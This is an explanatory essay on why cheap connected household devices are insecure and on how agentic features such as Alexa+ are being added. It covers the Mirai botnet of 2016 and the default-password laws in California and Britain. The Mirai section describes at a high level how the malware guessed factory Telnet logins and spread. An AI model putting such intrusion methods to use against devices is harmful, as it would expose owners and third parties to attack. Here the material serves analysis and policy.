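# Market pressure to make household devices act on their own, and the lessons of insecure connected products

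## Why cheap connected devices are insecure, and what an agentic device is

A connected device is an everyday product, such as a camera, a television box or an oven, that contains a computer and an internet connection. The connection lets an owner check on the nursery from work or turn down the heating from a train. Together, these products are called the Internet of Things, or IoT. *The economics of the security of consumer-grade IoT products and services* (McFadden, Wood and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that more than 10 billion connected devices were in operation in 2018, about 63% of them consumer products. The consultancy Plum produced the study for the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open and secure internet.

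Security did not keep up as more household devices went online. In 2015, Hewlett Packard examined ten common types of household device, including smart televisions, thermostats, door locks and alarms, and found serious vulnerabilities in 70% of them.

Makers are now adding agentic features. An agentic feature lets a product choose and carry out several steps towards a goal, such as ordering goods or operating other devices, without an instruction for each step. An agentic device is a connected device with such a feature. Many of the companies involved already sell connected products, so the commercial reasons why adding connectivity went badly are some evidence about how adding agentic features will go.

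### From remote control to planning

The maker of a connected front-door camera gives it a network address and a login so that the owner's phone can reach it from anywhere. Anyone else who finds the address and guesses the login can reach it too.

In February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of its voice assistant with agentic features, and gave the example of a broken oven. Alexa+ would search the web, find a repairer through the services marketplace Thumbtack, log in, arrange the visit and report back, with "no need to supervise or intervene". The software would make some of the decisions itself, whereas a person, either the owner or an intruder, still decides what the camera does.

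Several grades lie between the two, and a washing machine can illustrate all of them. With remote control, the owner presses "start" on a phone instead of on the machine. Fixed automation follows a rule the owner set beforehand, such as starting at eleven at night when electricity is cheap, and it does so even if the drum is empty. An assistant that obeys single commands turns one spoken sentence, such as "start the cold wash", into one instruction to one device. An agent works from a goal. If the owner says the washer no longer drains, an agent might look up the fault, find a repairer, compare the free appointments with the family calendar, book one and pay for it.

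Real products fall between these grades. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) describes a customer who mentions that a child's football shirt needs a deep clean but that the label allows only cold water. Alexa+ checks the washer's 30 cycles and selects a cold enzyme wash with an extra rinse and a slow spin. The customer never named a cycle, so the software made the choice, but it took only one step. Whirlpool, Bosch, the lock brand Yale and the camera brands Tapo and Eufy are among the first to connect their products this way.

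A language model usually does the planning. This is an AI system trained on text to produce language, and developers can connect it to tools so that it can act. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) describes one design, IoTGPT, which breaks a request into subtasks, translates each subtask into device commands and stores the results. When a later request includes a similar subtask, IoTGPT reuses the stored commands instead of querying the model again, because each query takes time, costs money and may produce a different answer.

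How much a product can do and how closely a person watches it are separate matters. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define "agency" as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which grows with the tools an agent can use. They define "autonomy" as the extent to which the developer designed the agent to run without its user. An agent that can only operate a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and much autonomy. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask for feedback has much agency and little autonomy. They grade autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or, at the highest level, observer. Their main claim is that the developer chooses the level, so even a very capable agent can be designed to ask permission before every action.

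Amazon's announcement put the oven's owner close to the observer's role. The procedure in Amazon's *How to Request Home Services with Alexa+* is more cautious. Alexa lists service providers and sends the request only after the customer has confirmed or edited it. A tester for Consumer Reports found that the assistant made its bookings through a short list of partner services, including OpenTable, Thumbtack, Ticketmaster and Uber, which is well short of moving freely around the web. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a comparison of published scales, likewise observes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. But the confirmation step is software, so a company could remove it after the sale without changing how the speaker looks.

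### Why security does not pay

Most flaws in cheap connected devices are ordinary, and fixing them costs money. Giving each unit its own password raises production costs, as McFadden and colleagues point out, so factories ship thousands of units with the same one. Small, cheap chips limit the encryption a device can run. Owners find it awkward to change the password on a device without a screen or keyboard, and many products cannot receive software updates at all. Engineers know how to fix each of these problems, but companies often don't, for economic reasons.

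One reason is information asymmetry, which means the seller knows the product's quality but the buyer cannot check it before paying. The economist George Akerlof described the effect in 1970, using the market for used cars, and McFadden and colleagues illustrate it with numbers. A town has 50 good cars worth $3,000 each and 50 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which, so buyers who think the odds are even offer $2,000. No one will sell a good car at that price, so only the lemons stay on sale, the price drops to $1,000, and buyers who would have paid $3,000 for a good car cannot get one.

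The security of a camera may be harder to judge than the quality of a used car. Product testers can compare picture quality or battery life fairly quickly, but *Internet of Insecure Things* (Kleinhans, 2017), a paper for the think tank interface, explains why they cannot do the same for security. Assessing the software takes more expertise and possibly access to the source code. Security also depends on how often and for how long the maker will send updates, which only the maker knows. Because neither makers nor reviewers give buyers reliable information about security, Kleinhans writes, it plays no part in the purchase and becomes a feature that "no one pays for". Makers then put their development money into features that bring a return, and the next generation of products is no more secure. Reading the box more carefully would not help much, since attackers have taken control of products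 certified for ZigBee, a popular wireless standard for household devices that uses strong encryption.

Better information would not be enough where the damage falls on somebody else. Such damage is an externality, a cost of a sale that falls on people who are neither the buyer nor the seller. The security specialist Bruce Schneier centred his case for regulation on this problem in *We Need to Save the Internet from the Internet of Things* (2016). He was writing after an attack on the website of the journalist Brian Krebs, one of the attacks that made the Mirai botnet notorious. A botnet is a large set of hijacked devices that one operator commands remotely, and Mirai consisted mostly of cameras, video recorders and home routers. The operator used it for a distributed denial of service (DDoS) attack, in which many devices flood a target with traffic until it stops working. The owners' cheap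 devices still worked, and they did not know Krebs. The sellers had moved on to newer models. Schneier wrote that "neither the buyer nor the seller cares". He compared the result to invisible pollution, and concluded that the market could not repair it and that governments would have to.

Some of the harm falls on the buyer, and McFadden and colleagues treat this separately, as a problem of misaligned incentives. If a burglar opens a garage through its connected lock, the owner loses the contents and the maker typically loses nothing. This owner, unlike the owner of a hijacked video recorder, has good reason to want a better lock, but the maker decided how much to spend on securing it.

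The pressure to launch early also discourages security work. Samuel Bieler, in *Market Dynamics Encourage Weak Security in Consumer IoT*, argues that developers who take the time to build in security may lose the first-mover advantage, which is the gain a company gets from selling its product before its rivals do. Security testing therefore adds delay as well as wages. The maker is certain to bear both before launch, whereas a break-in may never happen, and if one does, somebody else will probably pay for the damage.

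A maker that launches a secure product has to keep spending to keep it secure. A company that has built washing machines for decades is used to settling safety before the sale, by making sure that the motor is strong enough and the seals keep water off the electronics. Neither fact changes once the machine is in the kitchen, but software needs updates after the sale. Kleinhans gives the example of OpenSSL, a free software library that many products use to encrypt their communications. Its developers released version 1.1.0 in August 2016 and had issued six security updates by the end of May 2017, so a device built on it in summer 2016 needed at least six updates of its own to keep pace with one component. The maker also has to maintain its own code, and to replace or take over any outside component whose developers abandon it.

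Household products also last a long time. Schneier estimated that people replace a video recorder every five or ten years, a refrigerator every 25 and a thermostat "approximately never". Phone and computer companies can afford permanent security teams because they earn a lot from their software and compete partly on its safety. The maker of a router or video recorder earns a small profit once, when the device is sold, and may have had an outside contractor build it.

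### One camera maker's accounts

In an example with invented figures, a maker sells 100,000 cameras at a margin of $2 each, or $200,000 in all. Five years of security updates would cost $300,000.

| | Maker that sends no updates | Maker that sends five years of updates |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on 100,000 cameras | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of updates | $0 | $300,000 |
| Result | $200,000 profit | $100,000 loss |

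The updates cost $3 per camera. The careful maker must raise its price by $1 to break even and by $3 to earn as much as its careless rival. The two cameras look identical on the shelf, but the careful maker's now costs $3 more.

Suppose that buyers do value security and would pay $8 more for a camera if they knew it would receive updates. Updates that cost $3 are then well worth having, but buyers cannot tell which cameras will receive them. If they guess that half of all cameras will, they will pay about $4 extra for any camera, and both makers collect it. The careful maker earns $2 plus $4 minus $3, which is $3 per camera, while the careless one earns $6. Each maker does better by dropping the updates, and as more of them do so, buyers lower their guess until they will pay nothing extra. Any maker still sending updates then loses $1 on every camera. The problem is worse for cameras than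 for Akerlof's cars, whose quality was fixed before the sale, because a camera maker can decide not to provide updates after the customer has paid.

A trustworthy label would solve that version of the problem, because a maker could prove its promise and charge for it. But a label would not be enough if the insecure camera did its owner no harm and did $10 of damage to strangers. Even fully informed buyers would have no selfish reason to pay the extra $3 to prevent that damage.

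Selling more cameras helps somewhat, because most of the cost of writing an update does not depend on how many cameras receive it. The careful maker breaks even at 150,000 cameras, and at a million the updates cost 30 cents per camera. A big brand with a reputation to lose may well accept that. A small firm with a short-lived model has no realistic chance of recovering the cost of updates, which is one reason to expect the worst security in cheap, unbranded products.

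### Whether the market can correct itself

Badiei, Adams and Kane (2017) name Schneier and dispute his conclusion in *Markets vs. Mandates*. They wrote it for the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets. They argue that a few alarming incidents do not prove a systematic failure, and that an externality does not always lead to too little security. In their example, an insecure device causes an expected loss of $100 to its owner and $100,000 to everyone else, and securing it costs $50. The owner will spend the $50 to avoid losing $100, which also protects everyone else at no cost to them.

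The logic is sound, but whether it applies depends on whether the owner expects to lose about $100. An owner whose camera looks into a bedroom may expect a loss of that size. The owner of a hijacked video recorder that still records expects to lose close to nothing, and Schneier's account fits that device better. The example also works only if the owner knows about the risk and can act on it, which is a strong assumption when the device cannot receive updates.

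Badiei and colleagues name several private bodies that could do the work of a regulator. Microsoft, Amazon and Google run registries that identify connected devices and control which of them may communicate on a network. Such a platform can exclude devices that fall below its standard, and has a motive to, because a break-in would damage its network and reputation. An insurer can inspect a company before covering it, write security measures into the policy and check again at each renewal. Buyers and sellers can agree in the contract who pays for what, though Badiei and colleagues concede that few shoppers read the small print.

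Each of these has a gap when it comes to the cheapest products. The maker of a very cheap camera can sell it without joining anybody's registry. A contract between buyer and seller doesn't protect a stranger whose website goes down. Insurance depends on liability, since a maker that nobody can sue has little to insure against. McFadden and colleagues also expect insurers to set standards for device security, but as a result of laws that make manufacturers pay for negligence. Badiei and colleagues accept that the law has to assign liability somehow, but they oppose strict liability, under which a maker pays even after taking reasonable precautions. They think it would discourage new products without improving safety.

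Their case against regulation is stronger than their case for the substitutes. Rules take months or years to write, while attackers change methods in days. If every software update needed official approval, devices would stay vulnerable while they waited for it; some medical devices spend more than 20 months in approval. Officials will also tend to be too strict, because they will be blamed if attackers break into a device they approved, but nobody will notice if a useful product never reaches the shops. National rules also don't apply abroad. Schneier concedes this point, since an attacker can build a botnet from devices in Asia as easily as from devices in the United States.

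McFadden and colleagues took a position between the two camps. They thought market-driven improvements were unlikely to spread fast enough to offset the growth in the number of devices, at least in the short term. But they would turn to detailed mandatory requirements only if guidance, government purchasing standards, a trust mark and a few basic principles had failed, because the costs of such requirements might exceed the benefits.

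Badiei and colleagues say that nobody can be certain whether the market has failed, because nobody knows how much security it ought to supply. Vetrivel (2025) answers several narrower questions in *The Signals We Send*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology. The first result favours the market. Connected devices that experts rated one standard deviation higher for security and privacy (a typical step up from the average) had 56% more sales. The link was strongest among cheaper devices, which casts doubt on the idea that bargain hunters care only about price. In one online shop, devices with complete information about updates sold 69% more. These are associations, and we can't tell from them how much of the difference was due to security itself, because makers with good security may also have better-known names.

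Vetrivel's thesis found little improvement in device security, although makers would have reason to supply more of it if it sells. Across 428 devices from 23 manufacturers over about a decade, only three manufacturers improved their ratings, while twelve stayed level and eight showed no clear trend. Some later models lacked security features that the same maker had included in earlier ones. Internet cameras, however, scored well throughout the period.

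Vetrivel also examined more than 26,000 product listings to see what shops tell their customers. Dutch online shops, under pressure from a policy measure to disclose how long a device would receive updates, usually did so. Amazon and the Chinese marketplace Temu gave little or no such information. That counts against relying on large platforms to inform buyers unprompted, although Badiei and colleagues were referring to the platforms' device registries, not their shop pages.

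Testing the part of the dispute that concerns strangers requires more than sales figures. Researchers would need to compare the share of devices that attackers hijack before and after a rule takes effect, in countries with and without the rule, and track the price and variety of devices on sale. A marked fall only where the rule applies, with little change in prices, would support Schneier. If the share fell everywhere at the same pace, or if the rule mainly removed useful cheap products, the evidence would favor Badiei and colleagues. The comparison could miss a rule's benefits, because a maker may find it cheaper to build one secure model for every country than to build two. A successful rule could then improve devices in countries that never adopted it and appear to have had no effect. Old devices also stay plugged in for years after a rule changes what shops may sell.

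## The Mirai botnet of 2016

The botnet that attacked Krebs grew out of a racket in the video game business. In the mid-2010s, large multiplayer Minecraft servers earned substantial revenue. Paras Jha and Josiah White founded ProTraf Solutions, which sold server owners protection against DDoS attacks. According to *Mirai and Its Heirs*, a 2026 review by Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed devices, ProTraf launched attacks itself and then offered to stop them. Jha and White brought in a third man, Dalton Norman, to help build the botnet. All three later pleaded guilty to computer crimes.

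### How Mirai took over a device

Many cameras, video recorders and routers ran Telnet, an old service that lets someone log in remotely and type commands. Their makers had left it switched on, protected only by a default password, set at the factory and shared by many devices. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2017, Antonakakis, April and colleagues used Mirai's source code to reconstruct how it exploited this weakness.

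An infected device sends short probes to random internet addresses. When another device answers on Telnet, Mirai tries ten logins from a list of 62. If one works, Mirai reports the address and the login to a server that the operator controls. A separate program then logs in, checks what kind of system the device runs and installs a matching copy of Mirai. The newly infected device starts probing for others while it waits for an order to attack.

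Mirai also shut down each device's Telnet service and stopped rival malware, which kept other operators out. Restarting a device removed the infection but didn't change the password, so the device was soon reinfected. KrebsOnSecurity (2018) estimated that Mirai takes over the average cheap camera within about three minutes of it going online.

An earlier program, BASHLITE, had also guessed default passwords, using six user names and 14 passwords. Mirai probed faster, and its list of logins included the factory defaults for particular cameras and routers.

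### How large it grew, and where

A shortcut in Mirai's probing code let outsiders count the infected devices. Each probe carries a 32-bit number that is normally random, but Mirai set it equal to the address it was probing. Antonakakis and colleagues monitored a "network telescope", a block of 4.7 million addresses set up to record unsolicited traffic. In seven months they recorded 116.2 billion matching probes, compared with about 86 expected by chance. These came from 55.4 million addresses, far more than the number of devices, because home connections often change address. The team therefore counted how many devices were probing at the start of each hour.

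"Understanding the Mirai Botnet" also used other sources to identify the devices and the attacks. Internet-wide scans gave clues to the make of infected devices. Decoy machines and a public malware archive provided 1,028 samples of Mirai, and a program posing as an infected device recorded the operators' commands. Akamai, Google and Dyn shared records of the attacks they had dealt with.

Mirai started spreading on 1 August 2016. It had 834 devices probing within a minute, 11,000 within ten minutes and about 64,500 within 20 hours. The number at first doubled roughly every 75 minutes, more slowly than the earlier worm Blaster, which doubled every nine minutes. The botnet held 200,000 to 300,000 devices for much of the autumn, peaked at 600,000 at the end of November and shrank to about 100,000 by late February 2017. By the hourly counts, the botnet before the September attack on KrebsOnSecurity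 was about half the size of the 600,000 devices reported by the site.

The November peak came from a variant that spread without a password by exploiting a flaw in the interface that internet providers use to manage customers' routers. It cut off more than 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers in Germany. The company soon updated its routers remotely, and the number of infections then fell.

Some countries had far more infections than their share of devices offering Telnet would suggest. Antonakakis and colleagues compared each country's share of infections with its share of these devices on the dates shown here.

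| Country | Share of Mirai infections, 21 September 2016 | Share of devices offering Telnet, 19 July 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 15.0% | 7.9% |
| Colombia | 14.0% | 1.7% |
| Vietnam | 12.5% | 1.8% |
| China | 6.5% | 22.5% |
| South Korea | 6.0% | 7.9% |

Colombia's share of infections was about eight times its share of Telnet devices, probably because certain makers sold more there. The provider Telefónica Colombia had 11.9% of all infected devices in September, but its number had fallen by 98.5% by February. Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that some providers intervened. If so, companies could do something about infected devices they had neither made nor bought.

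The scans identified the type or maker of the device in only 31.5% of cases. Among those, Dahua, Huawei, ZTE, Cisco, ZyXEL and MikroTik had the most infected devices. Without sales figures, we can't tell whether Dahua's cameras were easier to hijack than others or just more common. Mirai's password list also covered products from Panasonic, Samsung, Toshiba and Xerox. The list shows only which products Mirai's creators were targeting, but it suggests that well-known brands also used shared passwords.

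### Krebs, OVH and Dyn

On 21 September 2016, Mirai hit Krebs's site with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the size of the average attack on it since 2012. Akamai, which had been protecting the site for free, withdrew because the attack was beginning to affect paying customers. The site was offline for nearly four days, until Google's Project Shield began protecting it.

Attacks on OVH, a French hosting company, had begun three days earlier. Pindrop, a security company, put their size at about one terabit (1,000 gigabits) per second. That figure is less certain than the one for Krebs, because Antonakakis and colleagues had no traffic records from OVH.

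The attack on 21 October affected many more people. Its target, Dyn, translated website names into the numerical addresses that computers use, and when its service faltered, many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal or Twitter. Censys gives an estimate of about one terabit per second for the attack traffic. The number of devices involved is uncertain. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2016), Dyn first reported tens of millions of addresses, but the list it later gave the researchers held 107,464. About 71% of those had been scanning the internet in Mirai's distinctive way, so hijacked machines outside the Mirai botnet may also have taken part.

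The attack on Dyn was probably aimed at game companies. Several of the attack commands against Dyn also targeted servers of Sony's PlayStation network, and other commands sent around the same time targeted Xbox Live and other game services. Antonakakis and colleagues think the operator took down the other sites by accident.

Between late September 2016 and the end of February 2017, researchers recorded 15,194 Mirai attacks on 5,046 targets. About half the targets were in the United States, which was not among the ten countries with the most infected devices when Krebs's site went down.

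### One supplier, many brands

The security company Flashpoint traced one of the logins on Mirai's list to XiongMai Technologies in Hangzhou, China. Flashpoint's *Mirai Botnet* reports that XiongMai sold circuit boards with preinstalled software to makers of video recorders and cameras, who put them in their own products. Flashpoint counted more than 515,000 vulnerable devices online in early October 2016.

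XiongMai had written the password Mirai used into the device's built-in software, and the device had no tool for disabling that login. An owner could choose a new password on the settings page, but that page controlled a different login, so owners who followed the usual advice were still exposed.

The study by Antonakakis and colleagues does not list XiongMai among the top makers, and it labels the company's password "H.264 Chinese DVR". Yet Flashpoint found that XiongMai products accounted for a very large share of the addresses that took part in the attacks. Even specialists could not tell from the device who had supplied it, so a shopper could not have either.

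Under this arrangement, nobody had both the means and a strong reason to fix the problem. The companies that put their brands on the devices had not written the software and may not have known about the hidden login. XiongMai could change the software, but shoppers had never heard of it. *Millions Of Xiongmai Video Surveillance Devices Can Be Hacked Via Cloud Feature*, by the Austrian security company SEC Consult, observes that XiongMai would have stayed unknown without Mirai. Security Affairs reported that SEC Consult had identified more than 100 firms selling XiongMai's equipment under their own names. Flashpoint warned retailers that attacks could damage their brands, but an owner whose recorder still worked had little reason to connect it with an attack on Twitter.

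The same gap exists further up the supply chain. According to Censys, chip makers supply ready-made software with their chips, and device makers build on it, often assuming someone else has secured it. Boa, a small web server program whose developers abandoned it in 2005, was still running on more than 500,000 devices in July 2026. Owners can't replace Boa themselves because the device accepts only a complete software package from its maker.

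After the attack on Dyn, XiongMai announced a recall and threatened legal action over what it called false statements. Krebs reported that the recall would cover millions of devices, but XiongMai's marketing director told Reuters that it would cover fewer than 10,000 (Toh, 2016, *Chinese Firm Recalls Up to 10,000 Webcams After Friday's Major Hack*). These were early batches of cameras made in 2014 and sold in the United States. The recall therefore covered at most about 2% of the devices Flashpoint had counted, and owners would still have had to send theirs back.

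XiongMai said it had discovered the Telnet problem in 2015 and switched the service off in devices shipped after September of that year. That may have protected new buyers, but recorders already in people's homes remained exposed unless their owners found and installed the new software.

XiongMai's devices remained insecure after the publicity. In 2018, SEC Consult found that they came with an administrator account that had no password, and that setup did not require the owner to choose one. Nine million devices were at risk, according to Help Net Security's *9 million Xiongmai cameras, DVRs wide open to attack*. SEC Consult had given XiongMai seven months' notice, but the firm's researchers, quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, said that XiongMai had not fixed any of the flaws.

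### What the attack on Krebs cost

*rIoT*, a 2018 study by Kim Fong, Kurt Hepler, Rohit Raghavan and Peter Rowland at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates what Mirai cost the owners of hijacked devices. The researchers infected devices in a laboratory and compared their electricity and bandwidth use with that in normal operation. The Register's *Mirai botnet cost you $13.50 per infected thing, say boffins* (2018) reports that only two of the products they bought could be infected with Mirai, a Samsung camera and a Dreambox video recorder. The researchers had to break into the camera by another route before they could switch Telnet on.

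The recorder used less than 1% more electricity when infected, and the camera used about 13% more on a wired connection. The researchers applied their cost model to the attack on Krebs, assuming that 24,000 devices attacked for 77 hours. They estimated a total cost of $323,973.75, or about $13.50 per device.

Bandwidth makes up nearly all of the estimated cost to device owners. Osborne's *Mirai DDoS attack against KrebsOnSecurity cost device owners $300,000* gives hourly rates of $4,207.03 for bandwidth and $0.42 for electricity, so electricity accounts for about $32 of the total. But a household that pays a flat monthly fee pays nothing extra for bandwidth. Krebs thought the researchers' figure was too high and raised this point with them. They conceded that the cost might never appear on a bill, but argued that internet providers have to supply the extra capacity and will eventually charge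 for it.

The number of devices is doubtful too. To produce 620 gigabits per second, 24,000 devices would each have to send about 26 megabits per second, which is a lot for a cheap camera on a home connection. Google logged 158,839 addresses in a one-minute attack on the same site four days later. The same bill spread over that many devices would come to about $2 each.

The doubts mostly suggest a smaller loss per owner, which strengthens the economic argument. An owner who stands to lose $13.50, or nothing, would not spend the $50 on security that Badiei and colleagues had in mind. The person who ordered the attack on Krebs paid a few hundred dollars, while Akamai estimated that continuing to protect his site would have cost millions. The Berkeley figure leaves out all of the victims' losses, so it measures only a small part of the damage. Krebs still saw a practical use for it, because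 prosecutors often need to show losses of $50,000 to $100,000 before they take a case, and thousands of small losses could add up to that.

### After the code became public

On 30 September 2016, nine days after the attack on Krebs, one of Mirai's creators published its source code on a hacking forum. Competing operators soon built their own versions, and Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. The published code contained 46 different passwords, and the samples the researchers collected over the whole period contained 371. The operators also attacked each other, and Mirai botnets targeted 47 of the 484 control servers the researchers tracked.

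An operator didn't need much skill. The botnet that attacked Dyn was one of the copies, and Antonakakis and colleagues saw no sign that its operators had improved the code. Yet it grew larger than the original by one rough measure, the traffic to its control servers from customers of a large American provider.

Publishing Mirai's source code helped attackers much more than it helped owners. Schneier (2016), in *Security Economics of the Internet of Things*, pointed out that most of the affected devices had no way to receive a patch, so knowing how Mirai worked did not make them safer. Satori, a later descendant, reached almost 700,000 devices, according to *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025). In early 2025, the internet company Cloudflare still ranked Mirai traffic third among the types of network-level DDoS attack it saw. Aisuru, the botnet behind some of the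 record attacks of late 2025, also descends from Mirai's code.

### Incentives or ignorance

XiongMai blamed its customers for not changing their passwords, according to IBTimes UK's *China's Hangzhou Xiongmai to recall devices in US linked to massive DDoS*. Censys makes a more careful version of the same argument. It found about 117,000 publicly accessible login pages for one type of home router, and attributes much of the botnets' success to ordinary people not knowing how to set up their devices securely. Better-informed owners would have protected some devices, but choosing a new password could not have protected the XiongMai recorders.

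The makers probably knew better. Antonakakis and colleagues note that the computer industry had spent two decades learning the relevant precautions from attacks on desktop machines. XiongMai admitted that it knew about the Telnet problem in 2015, and SEC Consult told it about the later flaws. The brands that bought its boards may not have known, but if so, that was partly because checking would have cost them money and earned them nothing.

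When Mirai attacked Deutsche Telekom's routers, the company's own paying customers lost their connections, and it fixed the routers quickly. XiongMai's customers mostly noticed nothing. This contrast fits the incentive explanation, although Deutsche Telekom could also act faster because it already had an update system.

Mirai is weaker evidence about how common bad security was. Antonakakis and colleagues counted the devices that Mirai captured, but nobody counted those that resisted it, so we can't calculate what share of connected devices was insecure. Still, the password list covered products from dozens of makers, so it is hard to dismiss the episode as one company's mistake.

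The case also only partly supports any particular remedy. A different password for each unit would have stopped the original Mirai, but not the November variant, which exploited a software flaw. Antonakakis and colleagues expected attackers to turn increasingly to such flaws, so they also recommended automatic updates and devices that accept no outside connections by default. Most of the infected devices were outside the United States, beyond the direct reach of an American law.

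## The bans on default passwords in California and Britain

California began to restrict default passwords in January 2020, and Britain followed in April 2024. Before California's restrictions began, the main legal check on insecure household devices in the United States was a law against misleading customers.

### Deception cases after the sale

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that no wider benefit outweighs.

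The FTC's first case about a connected household device was against TRENDnet, which sold home cameras it described as secure. A software flaw let anyone with a camera's internet address watch its pictures without logging in. In January 2012, a hacker posted links to the live feeds of nearly 700 cameras, some showing babies asleep in their cots. TRENDnet settled in September 2013. It had to stop misrepresenting the security of its products, set up a security programme and have outside assessors review the programme every two years for 20 years. It paid no fine, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the FTC Act.

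The router and camera maker D-Link fought its case. In January 2017, the FTC alleged that D-Link had advertised its routers as easy to secure, and that some of its cameras had a permanent login with "guest" as both user name and password. That September, a federal judge dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC had not identified any customer who had actually been harmed, but he let most of the deception claims proceed. D-Link settled in July 2019, again without a fine, and agreed to ten years of outside assessments.

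The D-Link ruling shows why such cases reached few makers. A deception claim requires a promise, so a maker that prints nothing about security on the box runs little risk of facing one. To support an unfairness claim, there must be an injury, and the owner of a hijacked video recorder may not have suffered any. XiongMai sold its circuit boards to other companies and promised American shoppers almost nothing. Each settlement also bound only one company and came years after its products had gone on sale.

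### California's "reasonable security"

California's governor signed Senate Bill 327 in September 2018, and it took effect on 1 January 2020. It applies to devices sold in the state that can connect to the internet, directly or indirectly, regardless of what the maker advertised. The maker must give each device one or more reasonable security features. These must be "appropriate to the nature and function of the device", suit the information it handles, and protect it against unauthorised access, changes and disclosure. A bedroom camera therefore needs more protection than a light bulb, but the law does not specify how much.

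The password clause is more concrete and applies to devices that people can log in to from outside the home network. The law treats the login as a reasonable security feature if each unit has its own preset password, or if the owner has to create a new one before first use. But the clause is "subject to" the general test, so it isn't clear that a maker with unique passwords complies with the law.

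The security researcher Robert Graham criticised the bill before it became law. He argued that insecure devices mostly need features removed, but that the bill required makers to add some. He also pointed out that a device may have separate logins for its settings page and Telnet. A maker could secure the settings page and leave Telnet open, as on XiongMai's recorders.

California's definition of a manufacturer leaves another gap, because it covers companies that have devices made on their behalf but not those that only buy finished devices and put their brand on them. The law does not require online marketplaces to check what they sell. Owners cannot sue under it, so only the state's attorney general and city and county lawyers can enforce it, and it sets no fine of its own.

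### From a voluntary code to the British Act

Britain began with a voluntary code of practice for makers of connected devices. The government published a draft with 13 guidelines in March 2018 and the final version that October. The first three guidelines were to avoid default passwords, give people a way to report security flaws, and keep software updated.

Few makers followed the second guideline, which is the easiest to check because a maker either has a public reporting channel or does not. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of popular makers worldwide that had such a channel in each year since the code appeared. The security company Copper Horse runs the survey and employs the researchers, one of whom, David Rogers, had a leading part in writing the code.

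| Year | Makers with a way to report flaws | Step in Britain or at ETSI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | Voluntary code |
| 2019 | 13.3% | First ETSI specification |
| 2020 | 18.9% | European standard EN 303 645 |
| 2021 | 21.6% | Bill introduced in Parliament |
| 2022 | 27.1% | Act passed |
| 2023 | 24.0% | Detailed regulations made |
| 2024 | 35.6% | Duties take effect |
| 2025 | 40.5% | First full year of duties |

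The fall in 2023 came when the researchers greatly enlarged their sample. Three years after the code, almost four in five makers still had no reporting channel. The trade publication ITPro also judged, in *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act*, that the voluntary guidelines had had little effect.

The code was more successful as a basis for later rules. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned it into a technical specification in February 2019 and into a full European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. The standard keeps the code's 13 headings and adds more precise provisions that a laboratory can test. Governments elsewhere could then refer to it without adopting a British document, and several have based security labels on it.

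The British government meanwhile moved towards compulsory rules. In 2019, it consulted on three options: a compulsory label, a ban on selling products that did not meet the first three guidelines, and a ban on selling products that did not meet all 13. It chose to start with the first three guidelines. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act became law in December 2022, and its duties for connected products took effect on 29 April 2024.

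### The three duties

The Act itself mostly creates powers. The duties are in *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023).

The first duty requires every password to be unique to the individual product or chosen by the user. A unique password must not be easy to guess. Makers can't number passwords in sequence ("password1", "password2"), base them on public information, or derive them from the serial number unless they scramble it with a method that cryptographers accept. The rule does not apply while the product is in its factory default state. As *The teeth of the UK's IoT security legislation* explains, a camera may therefore leave the factory with a shared password, as long as that password only gets the owner to the point of setting a new one.

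The British rule is worded more strictly than California's. It covers the hardware and all the software installed before sale. On a plain reading, XiongMai's hidden Telnet login would have broken it, however well the settings page was protected.

The second duty is to publish at least one contact for reporting security problems. The maker must also say when people who report a problem will receive an acknowledgement, and when they will receive progress updates until it is resolved. This information must be clear, free and in English, and nobody should have to request it or give personal details to see it.

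Third, the maker must publish the support period, which is the minimum time it will provide security updates, with an end date. The maker may extend the period later but may not shorten it. The published information must be clear to readers without technical knowledge, and a maker selling through its own website must show it as prominently as the product's main characteristics.

Neither the second nor the third duty requires a maker to fix anything. Had the British rules applied in 2018, XiongMai would have had to acknowledge SEC Consult's report and send progress updates, but not issue a patch. The 2023 Regulations also set no minimum support period. The third duty applies only to products that can receive updates, so a maker can avoid it by selling a camera that cannot be updated.

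The support period does help with information asymmetry. In the example of the two camera makers, a published end date would tell buyers which camera will receive updates. The maker cannot shorten the period, so it cannot charge extra for updates and then drop them. But an insecure camera that harms only strangers stays legal if its maker honestly states a very short period. Shoppers may also never see the date, because the prominence rule covers only websites the maker controls. It leaves out the uninformative Amazon and Temu listings that Vetrivel examined.

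### Who is liable, and for how much

The Act places duties on manufacturers, importers and distributors, including shops. A business that sells somebody else's product under its own name counts as a manufacturer, so each brand that bought XiongMai's boards would have been responsible. If a product has several manufacturers, each must meet the requirements.

Every product needs a statement of compliance, which the manufacturer writes itself. InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act* confirms that no outside body has to test the product. A manufacturer that follows the matching parts of EN 303 645 counts as compliant. Manufacturers and importers must keep the statement for ten years, or for the support period if that is longer.

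According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a manufacturer that learns of a failure must take all reasonable steps to fix it and must warn its importers and distributors. If necessary, it must also stop sales and tell customers. The regulator can order a company to comply, stop selling a product or recall it. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, plus up to £20,000 for each day a breach continues.

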